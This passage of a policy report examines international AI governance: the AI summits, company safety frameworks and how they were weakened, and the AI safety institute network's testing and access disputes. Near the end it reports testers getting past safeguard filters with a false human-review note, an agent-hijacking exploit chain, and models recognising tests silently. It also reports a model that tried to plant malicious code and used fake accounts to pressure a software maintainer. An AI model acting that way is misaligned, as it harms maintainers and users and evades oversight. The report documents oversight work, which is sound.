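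Wheeler's two models would affect dependent states differently. The Financial Action Task Force can hurt a listed country because banks in the big financial centres become wary of it. This is close to Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect, and an American-led AI body could copy it by denying chips or models to countries that broke its rules, which would make the standard enforceable against customers. Basel rules, by contrast, require each government to discipline its own banks, so an AI version would require Washington to discipline OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two weeks before the lunch, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

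### The five questions

The G7 offer has no conduct to examine yet, so the test covers the two management standards and MCP.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Certified companies document their procedures, which many already had | JTC 21 rejected the text that large suppliers favoured; no clear change in products so far | Rivals built support for a competitor's design |
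| Cost | Audit fees and staff time | Audits and new paperwork, mostly still to come | Anthropic gave up ownership; rivals gave up the chance to set their own protocol |
| Reach | Any organisation that wants a certificate | Sellers of high-risk systems in the EU, but not frontier models as such | No obligations; suppliers and customers use the same protocol |
| Access | Any country can seek a seat at SC 42, with no right to anyone's models | National bodies vote; others can comment | Anyone can use it, but must still obtain a model |
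| Durability | Auditors could carry on without American companies | Depends on EU law, which the EU has already softened once | The code is public, so others could continue it |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has changed what companies do more than any of the ITU's AI work, though no state or international organisation was involved in it. Companies adjusted to one another because a shared protocol made all their products more useful. They lack that motive in safety testing, where a developer that does less than its rivals can save money and release sooner.

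Who benefits from EN 18286 will depend on what suppliers do once the high-risk duties apply. If a company redesigns its hiring tool for Europe and sells the old version elsewhere, the standard will protect only Europeans. If the company finds one version cheaper to maintain and sells the improved tool in Nairobi too, Kenyan applicants will benefit from a rule their government had no vote on.

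## Have the AI summits changed what frontier developers do?

Competition gives developers little reason to agree on safety testing by themselves, so outside pressure could change a lot in that area. Governments have tried to apply that pressure at four AI summits, held at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The summits have no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power to punish anyone. Each host chooses the agenda and the guests.

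### Bletchley Park

Before the first summit, the British government asked six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to publish their safety policies. All six did, though they mostly described what they were already doing. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it placed no duty on companies.

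A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with the leading companies that governments should help test new models. That job went to the safety institutes Britain and the United States were setting up.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would handle severe risks, before the next summit in France. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from an archive of AI policy documents. A company that signs agrees to:

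1. Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that the company would find intolerable without safeguards. It should be possible to check whether a model has crossed one.
3. Explain which mitigations would keep the risk below the thresholds. These could include changes to the model's behaviour or better protection for unreleased weights.
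4. Explain what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. If no mitigation can keep the risk below it, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company might add filters to block such questions, then test whether it can get round them. If the model still gives the instructions and nothing else works, the company must not release it or develop it further.

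This promise to stop applies regardless of what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one that sets them only for the worst imaginable disasters has promised little. A company may also change its approach, as long as it publicly explains the change and its reasons.

Shared thresholds would have closed the first of these gaps. At the end of the summit, the UK government announced that 27 countries would work on them. The Paris summit nine months later produced none, so companies still decide for themselves which risks are intolerable.

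The companies' promise of openness mainly benefits the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. The companies agreed to seek advice on thresholds from these home governments, as appropriate, and to share details with them that are withheld from the public. Of the 20 signatories, eleven are headquartered in the United States, three in China, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada and France. A ministry in Nairobi that runs its services on one of these companies' models has no claim to those details.

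China's government signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, the governments' statement, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. However, the Chinese company Zhipu signed the company commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist then leading the summits' scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promises but said regulation would have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported.

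### The Paris deadline

France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and public benefit than to severe risks. About 60 countries, including China, signed its closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The statement contained no new requests for frontier developers, but the summit was the deadline for the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

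The dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of the frameworks. The information on which companies lack a framework comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Framework published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| In the two months after Seoul | Naver, Magic |
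| 3–11 February 2025, up to the end of the Paris summit | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia |
| Only a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Six companies published safety frameworks in the nine days up to the end of the Paris summit, the deadline they had agreed to nine months earlier. That timing is hard to explain without the Seoul commitments. Nvidia, which signed later than those six, followed within a week. The deadline had less effect on quality. xAI published a draft and did not release the final version until 20 August 2025.

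The eight companies without a framework, none of which was punished, include all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem is not specific to China, since the other five are American, French, Korean and Emirati. In July 2026 Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

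### How much did Seoul add?

Twelve of the 20 signatories have a framework, but three had one before they signed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the Seoul commitments drew on those three companies' frameworks. At most, then, the summit spread an existing practice from the leaders to other companies.

The effectiveness score that Helm and Sprinz used for pollution treaties can roughly estimate the size of this effect. Twelve companies have published, out of a possible 20, so the score depends on how many would have published without Seoul.

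- If nobody else would have published, the number without Seoul is 3. The score is (12 − 3) / (20 − 3), or 0.53.
- If the earlier trend would have continued, the number is higher. Three frameworks appeared in the eight months before Seoul, so another three or so could have appeared in the nine months to February 2025, for a total of 6. The score is (12 − 6) / (20 − 6), or 0.43.

If the same trend had continued to December 2025, ten companies would have published without Seoul and the score would be only 0.2, which would mean that the summit mainly made companies publish sooner. But three documents are weak evidence of a trend, and Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026, has no framework from a thirteenth company. If companies had been moving towards publication on their own, at least one of the remaining eight would probably have published in the 19 months after the deadline. The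 higher score therefore seems closer to the truth, although those eight may simply be the least willing to publish.

Publication dates alone do not show whether the summit influenced a developer. Google DeepMind published four days before the summit opened, but the meeting may well have set its timetable too. Magic, an American start-up, published in July 2024, but AGORA's copy of the signatory list from that September does not include it. Magic seems to have signed after it had already done what the commitments require. This is screening in von Stein's sense and should not count as an effect of the signature.

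The leading developers matter most to concerns about dependence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so its effect on publication among the leaders is limited to Meta and xAI.

Governments could also obtain promises without an international summit, as the White House did in July 2023 when it secured voluntary safety commitments from leading American companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several kinds of AI governance, credits Seoul with adding an international dimension but notes that participants still chose for themselves whether to take part.

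### What the companies changed afterwards

A framework helps only if the company keeps the commitments in it, and companies have repeatedly rewritten their frameworks. For 12 revisions by seven companies, Zhu matched every commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one and judged whether it had become stronger or weaker. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, moved to another document or disappeared.

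These are seven of the 12 revisions:

| New version | Weaker, moved or gone | Stronger | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI (June 2026) | 24 | 10 | 10 |

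The 75% excludes the 173 entirely new commitments. If these count as improvements, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes, and Meta's revision and Google DeepMind's latest one look like gains overall. A count also treats all commitments as equally important, which they are not.

The promise to stop has weakened the most. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. The 2024 version partly replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk until those measures caught up. The 2026 version dropped a pledge to pause training until the required security was in place. Anthropic now promises to delay only while it has a clear lead over its competitors.

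OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI also removed a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and did not include this in its list of changes. Google DeepMind's framework now lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of what would cross one threshold. The new wording refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to prove that a model has crossed the threshold.

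Meta's old rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release". Its new rule is to deploy with mitigations if strong evidence shows that they reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new rule is closer to the Seoul commitments than it sounds, because they also allow release once mitigations work.

The companies had promised in Seoul to explain such changes. Zhu found no explanation from xAI for any of its four revisions. Eight revisions came with an explanation, but these explanations left out 64% of the changes. They left out 30% under a looser standard, which counts a change as disclosed if the explanation mentions the general kind of commitment that changed. Under the strict standard, they left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for its largest.

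Zhu's method has a weakness that affects these figures. A Claude model did the first round of coding and other Claude models checked it. Zhu settled the disagreements, but no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and its frameworks are in the sample. The repeat runs agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but less well on whether the company had announced it, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% one.

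Other studies have reached similar conclusions. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B minus.

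*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better using practices that already exist. The commitments require verifiable thresholds, yet every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify.

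Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not behaviour. Some companies may be more careful in private than in their documents, and others may write ambitious frameworks because they will never build a model that tests them. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers.

There is a serious argument for making pledges depend on what competitors do. If the most careful company stops alone, customers and researchers may move to a less careful one, and the danger may not fall. Stelling and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

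Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's model of trade treaties predicts roughly this outcome for a body that cannot punish anyone. Most companies published a framework because doing so puts them at little disadvantage, whatever their rivals do. Companies kept these frameworks but weakened their promises to stop, because stopping puts a company at a severe disadvantage unless its rivals stop too.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such offer depended on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at once under terms that everyone could verify. Keohane would recognise this as a problem that institutions exist to solve. The companies say they would adjust if they could trust the others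 to do the same, but no summit has given them a way to verify that the others have.

### From promise to law

Some of what companies promised in Seoul is now close to a legal duty. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding duties under the AI Act. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026.

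| | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 20 companies that signed | Signatories; the AI Act binds other developers of such models too | Large frontier developers |
| Framework | Publish it | Give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish it and follow it |
| Risk too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed | Follow the company's own framework |
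| Changes to the framework | Public update with reasons | Changelog to the AI Office within five business days | New version and justification within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | General promise to work towards sharing information | Report in 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

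The Seoul summit cannot have caused the European duties, because EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened, after three years of negotiation. The summits more plausibly influenced the details. Bengio, who led the summits' scientific report, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's safety measures with what companies were already doing. This makes it harder for a company to object that a requirement is impossible.

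California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently. They thus used the voluntary practice as an argument for the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so legislators might have made the same argument without it, though it would have been weaker with three examples than with 12.

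The companies' positions on the Code do not match their positions on the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined. The Future of Life Institute found no public stance from Zhipu, the only China-based company in its index that had signed in Seoul. SB 53 may also not apply to some of the companies that never published a framework, since Schwab and colleagues estimated that Mistral's models fall below California's computing threshold.

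Making companies' safety frameworks legally enforceable has not restored the original promises. Under SB 53, a company must follow its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes a justification. In February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause training and explained at length why. Fines for breaking promises also give companies a reason to promise less, though there is no clear sign yet that this is happening. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before January 2026 and 72% afterwards, but each period had only a handful of revisions, too few to settle the question.

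Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every substantive change and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would not stop a company from lowering its standards, but regulators and journalists would see it happen.

### New Delhi changes the subject

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues) traces how the summits moved from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to its practical effects at New Delhi, where India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Many developing countries had wanted this change. A government whose citizens cannot use a model in their own language has good reason to put that problem ahead of the risk that AI helps someone make nerve agents.

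The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises from frontier developers and Indian companies. The companies would publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They would also strengthen tests of how well their systems work in different languages and cultures, according to Fortune (2026). Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reported that the signatories remain free to choose their own tools and methods of evaluation.

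The leading companies had already started on both. Anthropic had published regular analyses of how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. In November 2025 OpenAI also introduced a test of its models' knowledge of Indian culture in 12 languages. The commitments may still push slower companies to follow, as those made in Seoul did, but they have no deadline like the one in Paris.

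Both promises also suit the companies' commercial interests. A model that works well in Tamil or Swahili can win more customers, and findings about productivity can help to sell it. This is closer to harmony, in Keohane's sense, than to cooperation, though the benefit to users could still be large. The usage data would be more valuable to governments if they could query it themselves, but under the commitment the company decides what to analyse and release.

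Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The delegation did not object to the rest of the programme. India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, the same week, and Fortune reported that relations between the two countries had warmed significantly.

Fortune put the summit's boost to investment at $200 billion. A year earlier, France had announced €109 billion in private AI investment at its own summit. Some of this money would probably have arrived without a summit, because investors and hosts like to save announcements for a large audience. The data centres it pays for will mostly need imported chips, so the pledges may give the hosts more computing power without making them less dependent on foreign suppliers.

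### The G7's questionnaire

The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies began a parallel effort in Hiroshima in May 2023. That October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under a reporting system added in February 2025, a company answers a long questionnaire on seven subjects, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers in full.

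The G7 asks every company the same questions, which solves a problem that the Seoul commitments left open. Safety frameworks differ so much in form that Stelling and colleagues needed 65 criteria to compare 12 of them. But companies report on themselves, and the G7 system has no penalty for leaving something out.

Of the six companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index with headquarters in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantial reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had submitted nothing. The three that reported are the same three that had a safety framework before the Seoul summit. A voluntary questionnaire seems to attract the companies already most willing to disclose, so it does little to change the others. The Seoul commitments did better with Meta and xAI, possibly because a summit gives journalists an occasion to ask which companies have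 missed a deadline.

### The five questions

| | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments | G7 Hiroshima reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Nine more signatories published frameworks, six of them in the nine days up to the Paris deadline; leaders later loosened their promises to stop | Leading companies had already begun both activities | Companies answer common questions, but mostly those already open about safety |
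| Cost | Drafting and some disclosure; nothing stops a company from weakening the expensive promises | Little, since companies choose the data and methods | Staff time |
| Reach | Suppliers accept duties but set their own thresholds | Suppliers accept duties that they can largely define | Suppliers answer questions, with no penalty for refusing |
| Access | Anyone can read the frameworks; more detail goes to home governments | Published findings, with no right to the data | Anyone can read the answers |
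| Durability | Frameworks survived Washington's refusal to sign in Paris; EU and Californian law now support them | Too early to tell | The OECD can keep publishing, if companies keep answering |

The frameworks have proved more durable than one might expect. Five American companies published their first frameworks in the same fortnight that the US government refused to sign the Paris statement, so they were not simply following its lead. Since then, the main support for the frameworks has come from the EU and California, which can fine a company whether or not it attends a summit.

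Dependent states have gained something from this without giving anything up. An official in Nairobi can read OpenAI's framework, compare it with Google DeepMind's and choose a supplier partly on that basis. The official cannot check whether either company followed its framework, because the fuller evidence goes to governments that already have legal power over the company. The frameworks also concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They offer no protection against the price rises or service cuts that a ministry running on a foreign model is more likely to face.

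## Does the network of AI safety institutes give its members access to frontier models?

Kenya belongs to a network of government bodies that test advanced AI models, so a Kenyan official who wanted to check a developer's safety claims would have one more place to turn. The network has given its members shared testing methods but no right of access to any company's model. The institutes that test frontier models before release do so under their own arrangements with the developers. In September 2026, Britain, which coordinates the network, learned that those arrangements are fragile.

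### Ten members and a new name

Other governments followed the United Kingdom and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Brazil are not members.

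The two founding institutes soon dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The network did the same at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is accurate, since the members mostly work on measuring what models can do.

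### What the members tested together

The network has run three joint tests. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released as an open-weight model that July. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent facts instead of relying on a text they had supplied. The most useful finding was that small differences in how an institute set up a test could change the score, so two governments might disagree about a model even if neither had made a mistake.

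Singapore led a larger exercise on languages in February 2025. Members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). An AI model graded the answers and people reviewed them. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than others, and the AI grader did not always agree with the human reviewers. The members concluded that literal translation was not enough. A prompt about cheating on an American tax form would reveal little about how a model handles mobile-money fraud in Kenya.

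In July 2025 members turned to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The tests used both open and closed models, with tasks taken from public benchmarks. In their report, members concentrated on methodological problems, such as how to judge an agent that reaches the right result in the wrong way, and wrote little about which model did best.

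The published lists of participants for the language and agent exercises name nine members, not including the United States. The others could evidently work together without the main supplier state, and Kenya would have struggled to run a Kiswahili safety test alone. This is coordination among dependent states, which is easy to miss when looking only at suppliers. But the members used models that were already available, and none of the exercises gave them early access to a frontier model.

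### What the 2026 guidance settles

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement on testing and five unresolved questions, which the members published in February 2026. Members agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. They disagreed about how flexible a standard report template should be, and had no settled way to test a whole AI product rather than the model inside it.

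They turned some of this into a practical guide, which was ready when they met in Seoul that summer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside testers who use existing sets of questions and let software grade the answers. Its most concrete advice is to divide the questions into separate groups. Suppose a tester in Nairobi has 500 questions in Kiswahili. She might use five to see how the model behaves and about 375 to find the instructions and settings that bring out its best performance. She would set aside the other 120 for the final run and report only the score on those. The score on the 375 would partly reflect how long she had spent adjusting the test.

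According to the guide, testers should also always grade different models in the same way, but they need not always give the models identical instructions, because wording that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. They should record whether safeguards were on, check any AI grader against human judgments, and report how uncertain the result is.

Much of what governments most want to know is outside the guide's scope. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things they otherwise could not. It also does not explain how to interpret the results, which a ministry choosing a supplier would need to know. It leaves open whether a cheaper, cut-down test counts as good practice and what a tester with little money should do first. Nobody has a reliable way to detect when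 a model recognises a test but does not mention it. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will pay particular attention to agents next.

The American institute, CAISI, has been open about its aims in this work. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that its participation was meant to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The guide supports that claim, since it refers readers to a draft NIST document about ten times.

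Other governments presumably pursue their interests there too, and the guide also recommends testing software from Britain and Singapore. Advice about keeping 120 questions aside seems unlikely to favour American companies. The influence would matter more if the members agreed on what counts as an adequate test of an agent, because a developer could then cite a lenient standard to customers everywhere. The country that arrives with a draft has an advantage, as it does in the standards committees.

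### Who can get hold of a model

Good methods are of limited use without something to test, and what a tester can learn depends on the kind of access it has.

| What the tester has | What it can learn | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open weights | Most of what the model can do, including with its safeguards removed | Nobody's once the weights are public, though it needs the hardware |
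| An ordinary customer account | How the released product behaves with its filters on | The company's, and its home government's if that government restricts exports |
| The model before release | Whether it has a serious flaw while the developer can still hold it back | The developer's, for each model |
| The model with some safeguards off | What it could do if the filters failed | The developer's, for each model |

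The United States secured early access through its own agreements, which its institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these agreements, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. Later that year the two institutes published results from their joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

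Britain needs developers' consent to get access to their frontier models, and it has signed broader deals with some of them. In 2025 the government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's covers closer cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the use of OpenAI's products in public services and possible investment in data centres. AISI reports that it also has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. These deals give both sides more to lose if relations break down, but they don't prove that Britain awards government contracts in exchange for access.

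The access can go well beyond a customer's. When the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, it had a version without the cyber safeguards on the company's generally available models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). No comparable arrangement for Kenya is public.

A private organisation can be better placed than a government to get access to a frontier model. METR (2026) got access to Claude Mythos 5.2 without belonging to any intergovernmental body, and dated its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. It worked under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

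### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It released later versions as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Mythos, which is the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. The Mythos line became the clearest test of who gets access to frontier models and when.

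| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; the UK institute tests it |
| May | The UK institute tests a newer version; members of the European Parliament ask for EU access |
| June | Anthropic agrees in principle to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access; Washington temporarily bars foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a UK pre-release test |
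| About 10 September | The EU agency is testing Mythos 5 |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed the request |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, with a system card that covers UK testing |

In its April test, the UK institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The European Union belonged to the same network of institutes but had no model to test. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. ENISA's first tests came five months after Mythos was announced, according to The Next Web's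 *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached ENISA within about a week of its release.

The American export ban probably explains part of the delay after June, but it cannot explain the delay in April and May. While ENISA waited, the Commission also gained powers in August to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, and it said it would seek access if necessary. The Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement. If it did, European law secured access that membership of the network had not. ENISA is also separate from the Commission's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, so even if members had a right to access, ENISA might have needed further negotiation to get it.

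Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. A version with its safeguards on could behave quite differently from the one the British tested.

### Britain is left out

In early September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had access (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). According to the newspaper, it was the first major model released without the institute seeing it beforehand. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

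The UK government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, and noted that it had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic gave no direct explanation. In its launch announcement, it said Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, as quickly as possible.

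Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came to light just after the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

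A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". British testers had received access to GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Either American officials had already examined the model or they had applied the policy unevenly.

There is a reasonable security argument for the request. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can is dangerous to any government that has not yet fixed its own systems, and the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On that view, Britain only had to wait. But testing before release is meant to find problems while the developer can still delay the launch, and a tester who gets access only afterwards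 has lost that chance.

Whatever the motive, Washington did not need a new law, because it asked Anthropic and the company appears to have agreed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House was already dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July. The cutoff closely resembles the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described, except that the customer cut off was a close ally's safety tester.

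On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and that American developers could again give Britain early access (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Access had evidently resumed by November, when Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2 with the model. The card has a section on the UK institute's testing, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No account credits the network with restoring access, even though Britain was coordinating the network throughout.

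### What the testers' findings changed

The best defence of government testing is that developers have fixed flaws because of it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

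OpenAI also credited the UK institute with more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Some of the reports led to product changes. Anthropic described similar work the same month. British and American testers had fooled early versions of its filters, for example by inserting a note that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that weakness, and it redesigned part of its safeguards after the testers found a more general way past them.

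These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in appearing to take outsiders seriously, but they describe specific flaws that the companies could have kept quiet about. Private testers might have found some of these flaws anyway, so the institutes deserve credit for part of the improvement. When OpenAI fixes a vulnerability in ChatGPT, the fix also protects a ministry in Nairobi, even though Kenya had no part in the testing.

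In July 2026, the UK institute discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a piece of software and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic put the number of affected runs at nine out of 43. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice for cyber tests but no longer is. No real-world harm resulted.

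Anthropic ran its own investigation, but neither it nor the institute has shown that the model's behaviour was then fixed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model that British testers had not seen, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures, including the UK report, about how models had behaved in cyber tests.

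All these findings came from direct dealings between an institute and a developer. The network may have helped the testers compare results, but none of the documented fixes depended on it.

### What a smaller member can do with methods alone

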